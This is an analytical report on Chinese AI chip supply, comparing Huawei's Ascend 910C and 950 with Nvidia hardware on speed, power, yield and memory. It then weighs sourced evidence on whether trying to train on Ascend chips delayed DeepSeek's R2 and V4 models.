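The newer Ascend 950 is slower than the 910C on Epoch AI's scale, which divides a chip's peak speed by that of the H100, Nvidia's 2022 flagship. The 910C is worth about 0.8 H100-equivalents and the 950 only 0.5. Huawei cut the silicon in each package from two dies of about 665 square millimetres to two of about 400, probably to get more working dies from a Chinese factory. The 950 adds 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which suits training because it covers both very large and very small values. The 910C's 8-bit mode handles only integers, according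 to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Huawei engineers.

Huawei sells the 950 in two versions because it is short of fast memory. The 950PR has slower memory and is meant for prefill, the part of inference in which a model reads the prompt and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. The 950DT has high-bandwidth memory for work that moves more data, such as writing the answer token by token. Huawei planned to release the 950DT in the last quarter of 2026.

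Nvidia's lead is widest at four-bit precision, where the B300 reaches 13.5 petaFLOPS and each 950 chip reaches 2. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for a 950DT. At those prices, a buyer would need almost seven 950DTs, costing about $135,000, to match one B300's four-bit arithmetic. Bandwidth costs about the same on the B300 and the 950DT, so the 950DT is a much better buy for inference that depends on memory speed than for work that depends on arithmetic speed.

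Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, recently launched the Zhenwu V900. China Money Network relays a description of it as "China's most advanced domestic AI chip", but the description includes no speed to compare with the table. More is known about the Zhenwu 810E, which Alibaba unveiled in January 2026. It has 96 GB of memory and is said to be largely comparable to the H20. Tom's Hardware puts its memory bandwidth at around 700 GB a second, less than a quarter of the H20's. A chip with that bandwidth would not be comparable to the H20 for inference, so the figure may describe the links between chips instead.

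### Joining 384 chips into one machine

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 Blackwell chips in one rack with a network fast enough for them to work almost as a single chip. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 does the same with 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks.

Twelve of the racks hold 48 computers in total, each with eight Ascend chips, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. The other four racks hold only switches. Each computer has one link to every switch chip in those four racks, and each of those chips has 48 ports, one per computer. The network is therefore non-blocking, which means all the computers can send data at full speed at once. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between computers is less than 3% lower than bandwidth within one, and that the extra delay is under a microsecond.

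This helps most with mixture-of-experts models, whose tokens often travel between chips. On an ordinary cluster, engineers try to keep this traffic inside a single eight-chip computer. On CloudMatrix384, Huawei spread DeepSeek's R1 model over so many chips that each die held one expert. Each 910C then generated 1,943 tokens a second. DeepSeek had reported an average of 1,850 for each of its Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links. The two teams measured under different conditions, and Huawei was testing its own product. Still, a well-tuned 910C can evidently keep up with an H800 at inference, though the result doesn't carry over to training.

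A full CloudMatrix384 reaches 300 petaFLOPS at 16-bit precision, and heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* gives 180 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Huawei's system is faster overall because it has more than five times as many chips. It draws about 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, so it uses 2.3 times as much electricity for the same peak arithmetic. Patel and colleagues put the ratio at 2.5.

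The network also needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Each Ascend chip needs 18 of them because copper cables can't carry the signals between so many racks. Nvidia announced a similar 256-chip design in 2022 but dropped it because the transceivers and two layers of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei accepted those drawbacks because it had no stronger chip to put in a smaller system.

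Linking more chips together only helps up to a point. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, joins up to 8,192 chips and was due in the last quarter of 2026, but it can't connect them all to one another at full speed. Neighbouring chips have fast connections, while distant ones share links that may become congested. Epoch AI points out that Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network but hasn't published figures showing how much data gets across it. Without those figures, the number of chips in a SuperPoD is weak evidence of how well the system would train a model.

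### Who pays for the electricity

The extra electricity costs far less than the chips, but it is still a large expense for a company with many of them. At an assumed price of 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, running one CloudMatrix384 continuously for a year uses about $390,000 of electricity, compared with about $170,000 for GB200 machines with the same total peak speed. The $220,000 difference is around 3% of what its 384 chips would cost at $20,000 each. For a company running 100,000 of the chips, the difference is nearly $60 million a year, which helps to explain why Chinese tech groups complained.

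Local government subsidies cover most of this penalty. The most generous reported discount halves the electricity bill, cutting the cost of the same peak arithmetic from 2.3 times Nvidia's to about 1.2 times. Subsidies can make a domestic cluster affordable, but they don't reduce the electricity it uses or the time it takes to train a model.

Electricity doesn't seem to limit how many chips China can run either. Patel and colleagues note that since about 2011 China has added as much generating capacity as the whole American grid has, and they conclude that it is short of chips, not power. An American company with a fixed supply of power from the grid would find Huawei's design much harder to accept.

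### One training run on two kinds of chip

The formula in the first section can be split a little further, to separate slow running from time when the cluster isn't running at all:

T = C / (n × p × u × r)

C, n and p mean the same as before, r is the share of time when the chips are not stopped by a failure, and u is now their utilisation during that time only.

Take a run of 10²⁵ operations on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. The peak speed of each chip is 7.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Suppose that u is 40% and r is 90%, both respectable values for a mature cluster. Then

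T = 10²⁵ / (8,192 × 7.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 4.3 million seconds

or about 50 days. A GB200's peak is 2.5 × 10¹⁵, so the same number of those chips would finish in just under 16 days on the same assumptions.

An Ascend cluster will probably have lower u and r. Epoch AI expects lower utilisation because Huawei's CANN software is less mature, but gives no measured figure for training. The lower values in the table below are therefore assumptions, chosen to show how much u and r matter. The last two columns show how many 910Cs a firm would need to finish as quickly as 8,192 Nvidia chips.

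| 8,192 chips | Utilisation | Time running | Length of run | 910Cs needed to match the H200s | 910Cs needed to match the GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | 40% | 90% | 16 days | | |
| Nvidia H200 | 40% | 90% | 40 days | | |
| Ascend 910C | 40% | 90% | 50 days | 10,400 | 26,200 |
| Ascend 910C | 30% | 80% | 75 days | 15,600 | 39,300 |
| Ascend 910C | 20% | 80% | 113 days | 23,300 | 59,000 |

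In the 75-day case, the slower chip makes the training run 3.2 times as long as on GB200s. Lower utilisation multiplies that by 1.33 and extra stoppages by 1.13, so the run takes 4.8 times as long overall. Compared with H200s, the chip itself lengthens the run by a factor of only about 1.3, so utilisation and stoppages together matter more than the hardware. The quality of Huawei's software is therefore the most important unknown in how much the H200 restrictions slow training, and engineers can improve it without a new chip.

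Nvidia's advantage grows if a developer trains in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek did for much of its V3 model. In the best case, this would halve the GB200 run to eight days, though the gain is smaller in practice because some calculations need more than 8 bits. The 910C run would still take 50 days, because the chip's integer mode is no substitute for the 8-bit format DeepSeek used. The 950DT can use that format, and 8,192 of them would take about 39 days if they ran 90% of the time at 40% utilisation.

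The chip counts in the table are also too low, because they don't account for the extra time that a cluster with three to seven times as many chips loses to communication and failures. A firm can usually make up for slower chips by buying more, if it can get them.

### How many chips China can make

Chinese companies are expected to supply about 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, against demand for more than 5 million, according to China Money Network. Roughly a million of these were to be made abroad, so "domestic" chips here are Chinese-designed but not always made in China.

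The forecast of 3.5 million may be too high. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports figures from IDC, a market research firm, for data-centre AI chips shipped in China in the first half of the year. Nvidia's 678,000 chips were 34% of the market, so the total was about 2 million, of which Chinese suppliers shipped at most 1.3 million. They would have to ship more than 2.1 million in the second half to reach 3.5 million, unless the forecast counts smaller chips that IDC leaves out. If they fall short, the gap between supply and demand will exceed 1.5 million.

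The chips Chinese firms are buying instead suggest that the shortage is real. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*, citing the Financial Times, reports that they have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation chips to fill the gap. These chips suit simpler work and are a poor substitute for a proper training cluster. Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* reports that the largest firms ordered 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards despite warnings that Nvidia could supply only about 10% of them. Firms may have ordered more than they needed to secure a share, so 3 million probably overstates demand.

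Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier, and memory decides which chips it can make. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, in this mix:

| Chip | Units | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
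| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Half of Huawei's output is a chip built around slower memory and aimed at prefill. All 1.5 million chips together amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce worldwide. The split between chip types is uncertain, but the 1.5 million total is better supported, because the Wall Street Journal separately reported that Huawei expected to ship that many. The smuggling estimate is close to guesswork because it relies on unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenues.

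High-bandwidth memory is hard to make because the manufacturer has to stack thin memory dies and connect them vertically. Before an American ban took effect around the end of 2024, Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks from abroad. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile could supply about 1.6 million chips, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Patel and colleagues also describe a way round the ban that was still open in 2025. Suppliers attached memory to a cheap processor, which made it legal to export, and Chinese buyers then removed the memory.

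At the end of 2025, China's main memory maker, CXMT, was starting only about 5,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory a month. Each wafer is a silicon disc that is cut into many memory chips. CXMT was expected to reach 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, but turning a new wafer into part of a finished AI chip takes about five months, so most of the increase comes too late for AI chips finished in 2026.

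### Yield, packaging and borrowed silicon

Processor dies are also a bottleneck. American rules keep the newest lithography machines, which print the circuits, out of China, so SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, makes Ascend dies on older equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC gets substantially fewer working dies from each wafer than Taiwan's TSMC does on an equivalent process.

Yield, the share of dies that work, falls quickly as dies get larger, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly, the yield is

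Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre die would yield 12%. Applying the formula to Huawei's chips gives about 18% for a die the size of the 910C's and 35% for one the size of the 950's. Since more of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, SMIC would get about 3.3 times as many good ones. The 70% is only illustrative, but the calculation shows why Huawei might accept a smaller processor in exchange for many more of them.

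Huawei avoided much of this problem with the 910C by using dies made in Taiwan. Despite American sanctions, it bought about 2.9 million dies from TSMC through another company. Patel and colleagues estimate that these were enough for 800,000 of the older 910B and just over a million 910Cs. Results from 910C clusters are therefore evidence about Huawei's design and software, but much weaker evidence about whether China can manufacture such chips in bulk.

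Even a good die is unusable until a factory packages it with memory. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists advanced packaging, processor manufacturing and high-bandwidth memory among the technologies to which China has severely constrained access. According to Tom's Hardware, Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but some of them could have had to wait for memory. Chip designers compete for the same scarce supplies. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory in 2026, leaving the rest for Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others. If officials press every AI developer to buy domestic chips at once, the developers will mostly bid against one another until the factories expand.

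### Training and inference compete for the same chips

National supply is large enough for any one training run. Even the worst case in the table above, 59,000 chips, is about a seventh of the 910Cs that Huawei was expected to make in 2026. But a developer also needs chips for experiments, post-training and serving customers.

Serving users can soon take as much computation as training the model did. Inference takes about a third as many operations per token as training, so training a model on 20 trillion tokens takes as much arithmetic as processing 60 trillion tokens for users. A service handling a trillion tokens a day would reach that total in two months. Inference usually keeps the arithmetic units less busy than training does, so the same amount of arithmetic would occupy the chips for longer.

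Inference also brings in revenue immediately, while a new model earns nothing until it is finished. 中金在线's *AI芯片行业* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial portal, calls inference the main source of demand for AI chips in China, citing the spread of AI agents and company knowledge tools. A successful developer that can't buy more chips has to limit its service or take chips from training its next model.

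One large order can use up much of the scarce supply. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). That is half the 320,000 Huawei was expected to make in 2026. If DeepSeek got them all in one year, its training capacity would grow greatly, and other developers would have to wait or settle for a weaker chip. Getting priority from Huawei may therefore matter as much to a Chinese lab as the quality of the chips.

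### Leading in sales without leading in training

Domestic chips now make up more than half of China's AI chip purchases. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports IDC's figures for 2025, when Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of 4 million AI chips and Chinese firms shipped 1.65 million. In the first half of 2026, Huawei had 28% of the market, T-Head 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. These shares add up to 47%, and IDC tracked six more Chinese suppliers, so the domestic share was between 47% and 66%. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, gives a figure of over 50%, and 中金在线 gave one of over 60% in November. Both are consistent with this range.

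Part of the rise in domestic suppliers' share came from a fall in Nvidia's sales. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than in the first half of 2025, while Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more. A domestic supplier's share can grow this way even while its customers have less computing power than they wanted.

Market share also counts weak and strong chips equally. At Epoch AI's average of 0.59 H100-equivalents per Ascend, Huawei's 572,000 chips equal about 340,000 H100s. Nvidia's 678,000 chips would equal 100,000 H100s if all were as weak as the H20, or 1.7 million if all were B300s. IDC doesn't say which products it counted or whether they include the newest ones, as 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out. Nvidia may have supplied between about a third and five times as much computing power as Huawei.

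Most chip buyers don't train frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, many of whom were evaluating chips from Hygon and Cambricon. Companies like these mainly need to run models that someone else has trained. Only a few developers train frontier models, and the example above needs thousands of chips in a market that sells millions. If those developers did all their frontier training on Nvidia chips, national market shares would change little.

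Chinese firms can also use chips that don't appear in the 2026 sales figures, such as Nvidia chips from earlier years. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think-tank CSIS, cites an estimate that DeepSeek and its parent company had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in early 2025, including 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. The sales figures also exclude chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Tencent agreed to lease 100,000 GPUs in South-East Asia from the American cloud company Oracle, according to China Money Network, which says that such data centres have Nvidia's latest processors, including the B300. If all 100,000 were B300s, their combined peak 16-bit speed would equal that of about 320,000 Ascend 910Cs, three-quarters of the number Huawei was expected to make in 2026.

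## Did Huawei's chips delay DeepSeek's R2 and V4?

Trying to train on Huawei's Ascend chips probably delayed DeepSeek's R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model, by about three months, and V4, its next flagship, by two to six months. DeepSeek had tens of thousands of Nvidia chips in 2025, yet it tried to train its next model on Ascends, failed, and went back to Nvidia. The same failed run may have caused both delays, so adding them together could count the same months twice. The evidence comes mostly from unnamed insiders, from governments and companies with a stake in the answer, and from a leaked transcript.

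### The failed run of 2025

The Financial Times published the main account on 14 August 2025, citing three people familiar with the matter. They said Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1 came out in January, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). DeepSeek then ran into persistent technical problems while training R2. TrendForce's *DeepSeek R2 Model Launch Reportedly Delayed Amid Huawei Ascend Chip Hurdles* (2025) reports that Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's office. Even with their help, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek moved training to Nvidia chips and kept the Ascends for inference. *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025), another summary of the same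 report, gives the chip problems as the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch.

Huawei's engineers were on site, so it is hard to attribute the failure to inexperience with CANN. Few customers could expect that much help, and a firm with less support would probably have had more trouble. It is less clear which stage of training failed. DeepSeek had made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, which it had already pre-trained. R2 may have needed a new base model or only more reinforcement learning, and either is difficult to move to a young platform.

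Nobody outside the Financial Times knows the motives of its three sources, and someone at DeepSeek would have had a reason to blame Huawei's hardware for a failure in the company's own research. But the newspaper was not the first to connect the delay with Huawei. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues also say in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that their firm, SemiAnalysis, had already reported this in *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025). That article came out on 3 July, six weeks before the Financial Times story, so SemiAnalysis can't have copied the newspaper, though the two outlets may have spoken to the same people.

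DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's H20, according to Particle.news' *DeepSeek Delays R2 After Huawei Ascend Training Failures*, a digest of press coverage. The H20 has about a fifth of the peak speed of Huawei's 910C. If the digest is right, DeepSeek accepted a much slower chip because it could finish the job, which suggests that the problem was unstable hardware and immature software. But DeepSeek also owned faster Nvidia chips and may have used those.

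### Other explanations for R2

In June 2025, The Information instead blamed R2's delay on American restrictions, reporting that they had made H20 chips scarce and that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was still dissatisfied with R2's performance, according to TechNode (2025). The shortage was also making it harder for other companies to run R1.

A shortage of H20s is a weak explanation for a delay in training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, and by early 2025 it reportedly had about 50,000 chips of that generation, so a run like V3's would have used about 4% of them. Experiments and reinforcement learning need many more, but DeepSeek could start without waiting for new H20s. The shortage could have made R2 hard to serve to users, since the H20 is mainly good for inference, but DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to run. Zhou and colleagues found that it was already giving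 its own users slow service to keep chips for research, while use of its models on other companies' servers had grown nearly twentyfold. With those priorities, DeepSeek would probably have published a finished R2 and let others serve it.

Liang's dissatisfaction fits either story. Interrupted runs and numerical errors produce a disappointing model, but so does a research idea that doesn't work.

The other reported cause is slow data labelling, which Particle.news lists among the reasons for R2's delay. Reasoning models learn partly from problems and answers that skilled people have written or checked. In an unconfirmed transcript of a 2026 investor meeting, published in part by Momentum Works, Liang said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data and that the bottleneck was time, not money or chips. But he also said that Chinese labs had worked seriously on labelling for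 only about half a year. If so, the big labelling effort began too late to explain why R2 missed its May 2025 launch, and is more relevant to V4.

Nvidia's interest doesn't help much in choosing between the H20 and Huawei explanations, because both suited the company. The H20 explanation implied that the American ban was hurting Nvidia's customers, and the Huawei explanation implied that those customers still needed its chips. The Huawei explanation has better support because it accounts for the missed date, the return to Nvidia and Liang's dissatisfaction together.

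### What DeepSeek released instead

DeepSeek never released a model called R2. In May 2025, the month R2 was due, it released an updated R1, which was trained with more reinforcement learning and was noticeably better at coding. V3.1, released in August, a week after the Financial Times report, could switch between quick answers and longer reasoning, so it did part of what R2 would have done. V3.2 followed in December.

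All of these models were built on V3, which DeepSeek had pre-trained in 2024. DeepSeek kept improving that base through 2025, so it looked productive from its release dates alone, but it did not release a new base model until V4.

DeepSeek remained interested in using Chinese hardware after the failed run. It gave V3.1 a number format designed for what its announcement called "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). It now reportedly plans to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026).

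### When V4 was due

V4's expected release date kept moving back. Firstpost reported that DeepSeek would unveil it around Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February 2026. On 24 February Reuters reported that it could arrive the following week, and in early April The Information expected it within a few weeks. DeepSeek released a preview on 24 April, just over nine weeks after New Year. It did not release the official version of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, until 31 July. The expected dates came from journalists and their sources, so the nine-week gap is weak evidence that DeepSeek missed an internal deadline.

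DeepSeek's earlier pace is a better comparison. It released V2 in May 2024 and V3 just under eight months later, in December. V4 took another sixteen months, about eight months longer than V3. It would have needed some of that extra time on any chip, because it was a bigger project. According to Quartz (2026), V4's Pro version has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion.

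Slow arithmetic can't account for most of the extra time. If DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 35 trillion tokens, an assumed figure, the run took

6 × 49 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

This is the size of the run in the previous section, which 8,192 H200s could finish in 40 days. Even the worst-performing Ascend cluster considered there would have taken only about ten weeks longer. A delay of many months would have to come from failed attempts, software work or something unrelated to chips.

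### What insiders said about V4

The most detailed inside account comes from 36Kr, a technology news outlet in Beijing. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) translates the main passages. The reporter, Zhou Xinyu, linked V4's delay to DeepSeek's switch from Nvidia to Ascend chips for training and to changes in how the company made decisions. In mid-2025 DeepSeek had a fairly serious training failure. An insider told Zhou that the company was having to adapt to different chips at the time, that colleagues disagreed about the direction of training, and that Liang had made demands that were hard to carry out.

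ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, concludes that the pressure to prove Chinese chips "probably led to a failed training run that delayed V4 by months". The "probably" is justified because the insider described problems with chips and problems between people at the same time, without saying which caused the run to fail. ChinaTalk has less at stake than most of the sources here, but its judgement relies heavily on 36Kr's reporting.

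The timing closely matches the Financial Times account. DeepSeek is unlikely to have had two separate major failures with Ascend training in mid-2025, so the R2 run and the failed run in V4's history may well be the same one. DeepSeek could have planned to build R2 on a new base model, then eventually released a reworked version of that model as V4.

A few days after the preview, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, gave a more flattering explanation. It said that DeepSeek had given fast releases lower priority and spent months reworking its software to perform well on Ascend chips, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026). A state broadcaster has an obvious reason to present lateness as strategy, and Bloomberg's summary doesn't mention a failed run. But the broadcaster also has a reason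 to play down the drawbacks of self-reliance, so the account's admission that the work took months is somewhat credible.

Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026) reports that two people close to DeepSeek had described similar work to The Information in early April. They said DeepSeek had worked with Huawei and Cambricon over the previous few months to rewrite and test parts of V4's code. The rewriting therefore began around the start of 2026, at least several months after the failed run. DeepSeek's attempt to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025 was thus separate from its work in early 2026 to prepare a model to run on them.

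### Which chips DeepSeek used for V4

A senior Trump administration official, however, said in February that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official would not explain how the US government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove any technical traces of American hardware, which makes the claim hard to test because a lack of traces would not disprove it.

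The Information had already reported something similar in December 2025. Smugglers had installed Blackwells in data centres abroad, passed inspection, then dismantled the machines and shipped them to China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). The American claim was useful to people who opposed chip sales. Washington was arguing over the terms of H200 exports at the time, and two former White House officials immediately cited the claim, one as proof that all such exports were dangerous and the other as proof of how badly Chinese firms needed H200s. But making the claim also meant admitting that American controls had failed, so an official would have had less reason to invent it.

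Huawei claimed less than many headlines suggested. On the day of the preview, it said its chips had been used for some of V4's training, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips* (2026). The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* specifies that they were used for part of Flash's training. In a livestream about the work, Huawei's engineers described the Ascend range as "fully adapted" to V4 for inference, the South China Morning Post reported.

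If Ascend chips had pre-trained the Pro model, Huawei would very likely have advertised it, because it had a great deal to gain from that bigger claim. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba approached Huawei about new orders for Ascend 950 chips within days of V4's release, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026).

Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had trained V4 on Ascend processors, and Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoided Nvidia's supply chain entirely. But Reuters, in a story carried by The Standard (2026), reported that DeepSeek had not disclosed which processors it used. The Reuters report is more believable because it fits Huawei's own limited statement. In August an email circulated online in which Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, appeared to congratulate Liang on a model trained on Ascend. 凤凰网's *疑似任正非给梁文锋的邮件曝光* (2026) calls the email only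 "suspected", and its own commentary describes Ascend as one of V4's computing platforms. Even if the email is genuine, it is poor evidence about pre-training because it comes from the maker of the chips.

Liang's leaked remarks to investors point towards Nvidia. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, but DeepSeek paused a funding round partly because online reports of his comments had frustrated him, according to a Bloomberg story in Fortune (2026). That reaction suggests at least some of the leak was real. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, and Liang reportedly said that bigger internet companies needed them more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Liang had a reason to sound confident about his chip supply while raising money, but he had little reason to make up a claim about banned chips, because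 admitting to them brings legal and political trouble.

He also told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips no earlier than the fourth quarter of 2026, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Those chips would arrive about six months too late for V4. Huawei's older 910C was available but lacks the 8-bit format that DeepSeek uses. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) concludes that 16,000 Ascend chips could plausibly have handled DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training, but that nothing establishes that DeepSeek did pre-training on Huawei hardware. A Huawei-led team later post-trained V4-Pro on 910Cs, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026).

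These accounts can all be true together, except the claim that DeepSeek trained V4 entirely on Ascends. DeepSeek tried to train on Ascends in the first half of 2025 and failed. It then pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips, used Ascends for some of Flash's later training, and spent early 2026 getting V4 to run well on Chinese hardware.

The sources also disagree about which Nvidia chips DeepSeek used. ChinaTalk says it had only old Hoppers, while the American official says it had a cluster of Blackwells. A Blackwell's peak training speed is about two and a half times a Hopper's, so a large cluster of smuggled Blackwells could have made up several of the weeks that DeepSeek lost to the failed run.

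### Could inference work alone explain the wait?

If DeepSeek had returned to Nvidia for training by August 2025, preparing V4 for inference on Ascends probably didn't delay the model by most of a year. Shan and colleagues followed V4 after its release and found that tuning a model for a new chip goes quickly once the design is fixed. According to Firstpost, DeepSeek gave Chinese chipmakers a head start of several weeks. It would presumably have given them longer if it had thought they needed it. Engineers can also do much of this work while colleagues are still post-training the model.

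DeepSeek launched V4 before Huawei could serve it properly. The Pro version had limited capacity, and DeepSeek told customers that prices should fall sharply once Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume later in the year. If DeepSeek had been holding back a finished model for Huawei's hardware, it would have waited for those systems.

Some of the work went beyond tuning. DeepSeek wrote kernels in TileLang, adopted a 4-bit number format during post-training, and developed a fused kernel for mixture-of-experts layers that runs on both Ascend and Nvidia chips. Engineers had to make these choices before or during training, so designing a model for inference on Chinese chips can slow its development even when all the pre-training happens on Nvidia hardware. Nobody has said how much time this took. Inference work could plausibly explain the slip from February to April, but not the failure of mid-2025.

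### Other reasons V4 was late

During V4's training, the loss sometimes spiked because unusually large values in the mixture-of-experts layers grew as the model sent tokens to different experts. DeepSeek's engineers responded by choosing experts using slightly older parameters and limiting certain values to between −10 and 10. Both changes worked, but DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why, according to BestHub's *Why DeepSeek‑V4 Took Twice as Long*. There is little reason to blame Huawei for the spikes, though some observers suspect the hardware. Loss spikes are common on Nvidia chips too, and DeepSeek didn't name the platform in its technical report.

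DeepSeek was also losing researchers. The technical report marks ten of its nearly 300 research and engineering authors as having left, and at least five core researchers had gone since the second half of 2025, according to TechNode (2026), citing National Business Daily. Ten is a small share, but the five had worked on areas such as base models and reasoning, where a replacement needs months to catch up. The departures began around the time of the failed run or soon after, and the failure may have caused some of them. If so, the switch to Ascend also delayed V4 indirectly. But rivals with more money were hiring too, and Liang had chosen not to build a business that could match their offers.

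DeepSeek was also short of cash and computing power, which 36Kr reported was why it put off training V4 for image and other media generation. V4 might have come out even later without that decision, since leaving out a feature makes a model quicker to finish.

### How many months the switch cost

The table gives low, middle and high estimates for each model. They compare DeepSeek with a hypothetical version of the company that had the same Nvidia chips but never tried to train on Huawei's Ascend chips.

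| Model | Assumption | Delay caused by the switch |
|---|---|---|
| R2, low | Chips caused just over half of the three months between the planned launch in May and the report in August | about 1.5 months |
| R2, middle | Chips caused almost all of those three months | about 3 months |
| R2, high | DeepSeek worked on Ascends from February to July and could reuse none of it | about 6 months |
| V4, low | DeepSeek had to repeat one 40-day run and lost three weeks to inference work | about 2 months |
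| V4, middle | DeepSeek lost two months to porting and two to a run it had to abandon | about 4 months |
| V4, high | The switch caused three-quarters of the eight extra months since V3 | about 6 months |

The low figure for R2 is based on reading "main reason" as more than half. The high figure is unlikely because DeepSeek was still improving R1 and V3 during those months, so it can't have had everyone working on Ascend chips.

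The range of possible delay from the switch could be wider for V4. If the run failed mostly because of disagreements inside DeepSeek, the switch added little delay beyond the inference work. That would mean the sources for the Financial Times, SemiAnalysis and 36Kr all overstated the role of chips. At the other extreme, the switch could explain all eight extra months, but only if the larger model, the loss spikes and the departures caused no delay.

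If V4 is a renamed R2, eleven months passed between its planned launch in May 2025 and its preview in April 2026. Most of that time came after DeepSeek had gone back to Nvidia chips. From then on, Ascend training could delay the model only through the time already lost and the continuing work on portable software.

Only part of this delay can be attributed to a mandate. Officials encouraged the 2025 attempt. The 2026 inference work looks more like DeepSeek's own choice, since Liang reportedly told investors that he bought Huawei chips mainly to support a domestic ecosystem. He also had a commercial reason, because American export controls barred DeepSeek from buying the best Nvidia chips to serve its customers.

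Patel and colleagues go further and argue that R2 and V4 would have been out by September 2025 without American export controls. They say Huawei would have had enough memory to build far more Ascends, and Chinese developers would have had enough computing power. More Ascends would have helped with experiments and inference, but they wouldn't have saved a training run that failed because the chips were unstable and the software was immature. SemiAnalysis called for tighter controls in the same article, so it had a reason to emphasise how well the existing ones worked.

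### What rivals released meanwhile

DeepSeek's Chinese competitors gained ground during the delay. Alibaba used some of DeepSeek's core algorithms in Qwen3 and made them more efficient, according to TechRadar's *Chaos at DeepSeek as R2 launch crashes into hardware problems*. Tencent and Baidu had also released useful models by July 2025. Before V4 appeared, ByteDance's Doubao had become the most-downloaded chatbot in China, and Z.AI and MiniMax had listed on the stock market and found customers abroad. DeepSeek would have lost some of this ground anyway, because Liang had little interest in consumer products and at one point considered closing them down.

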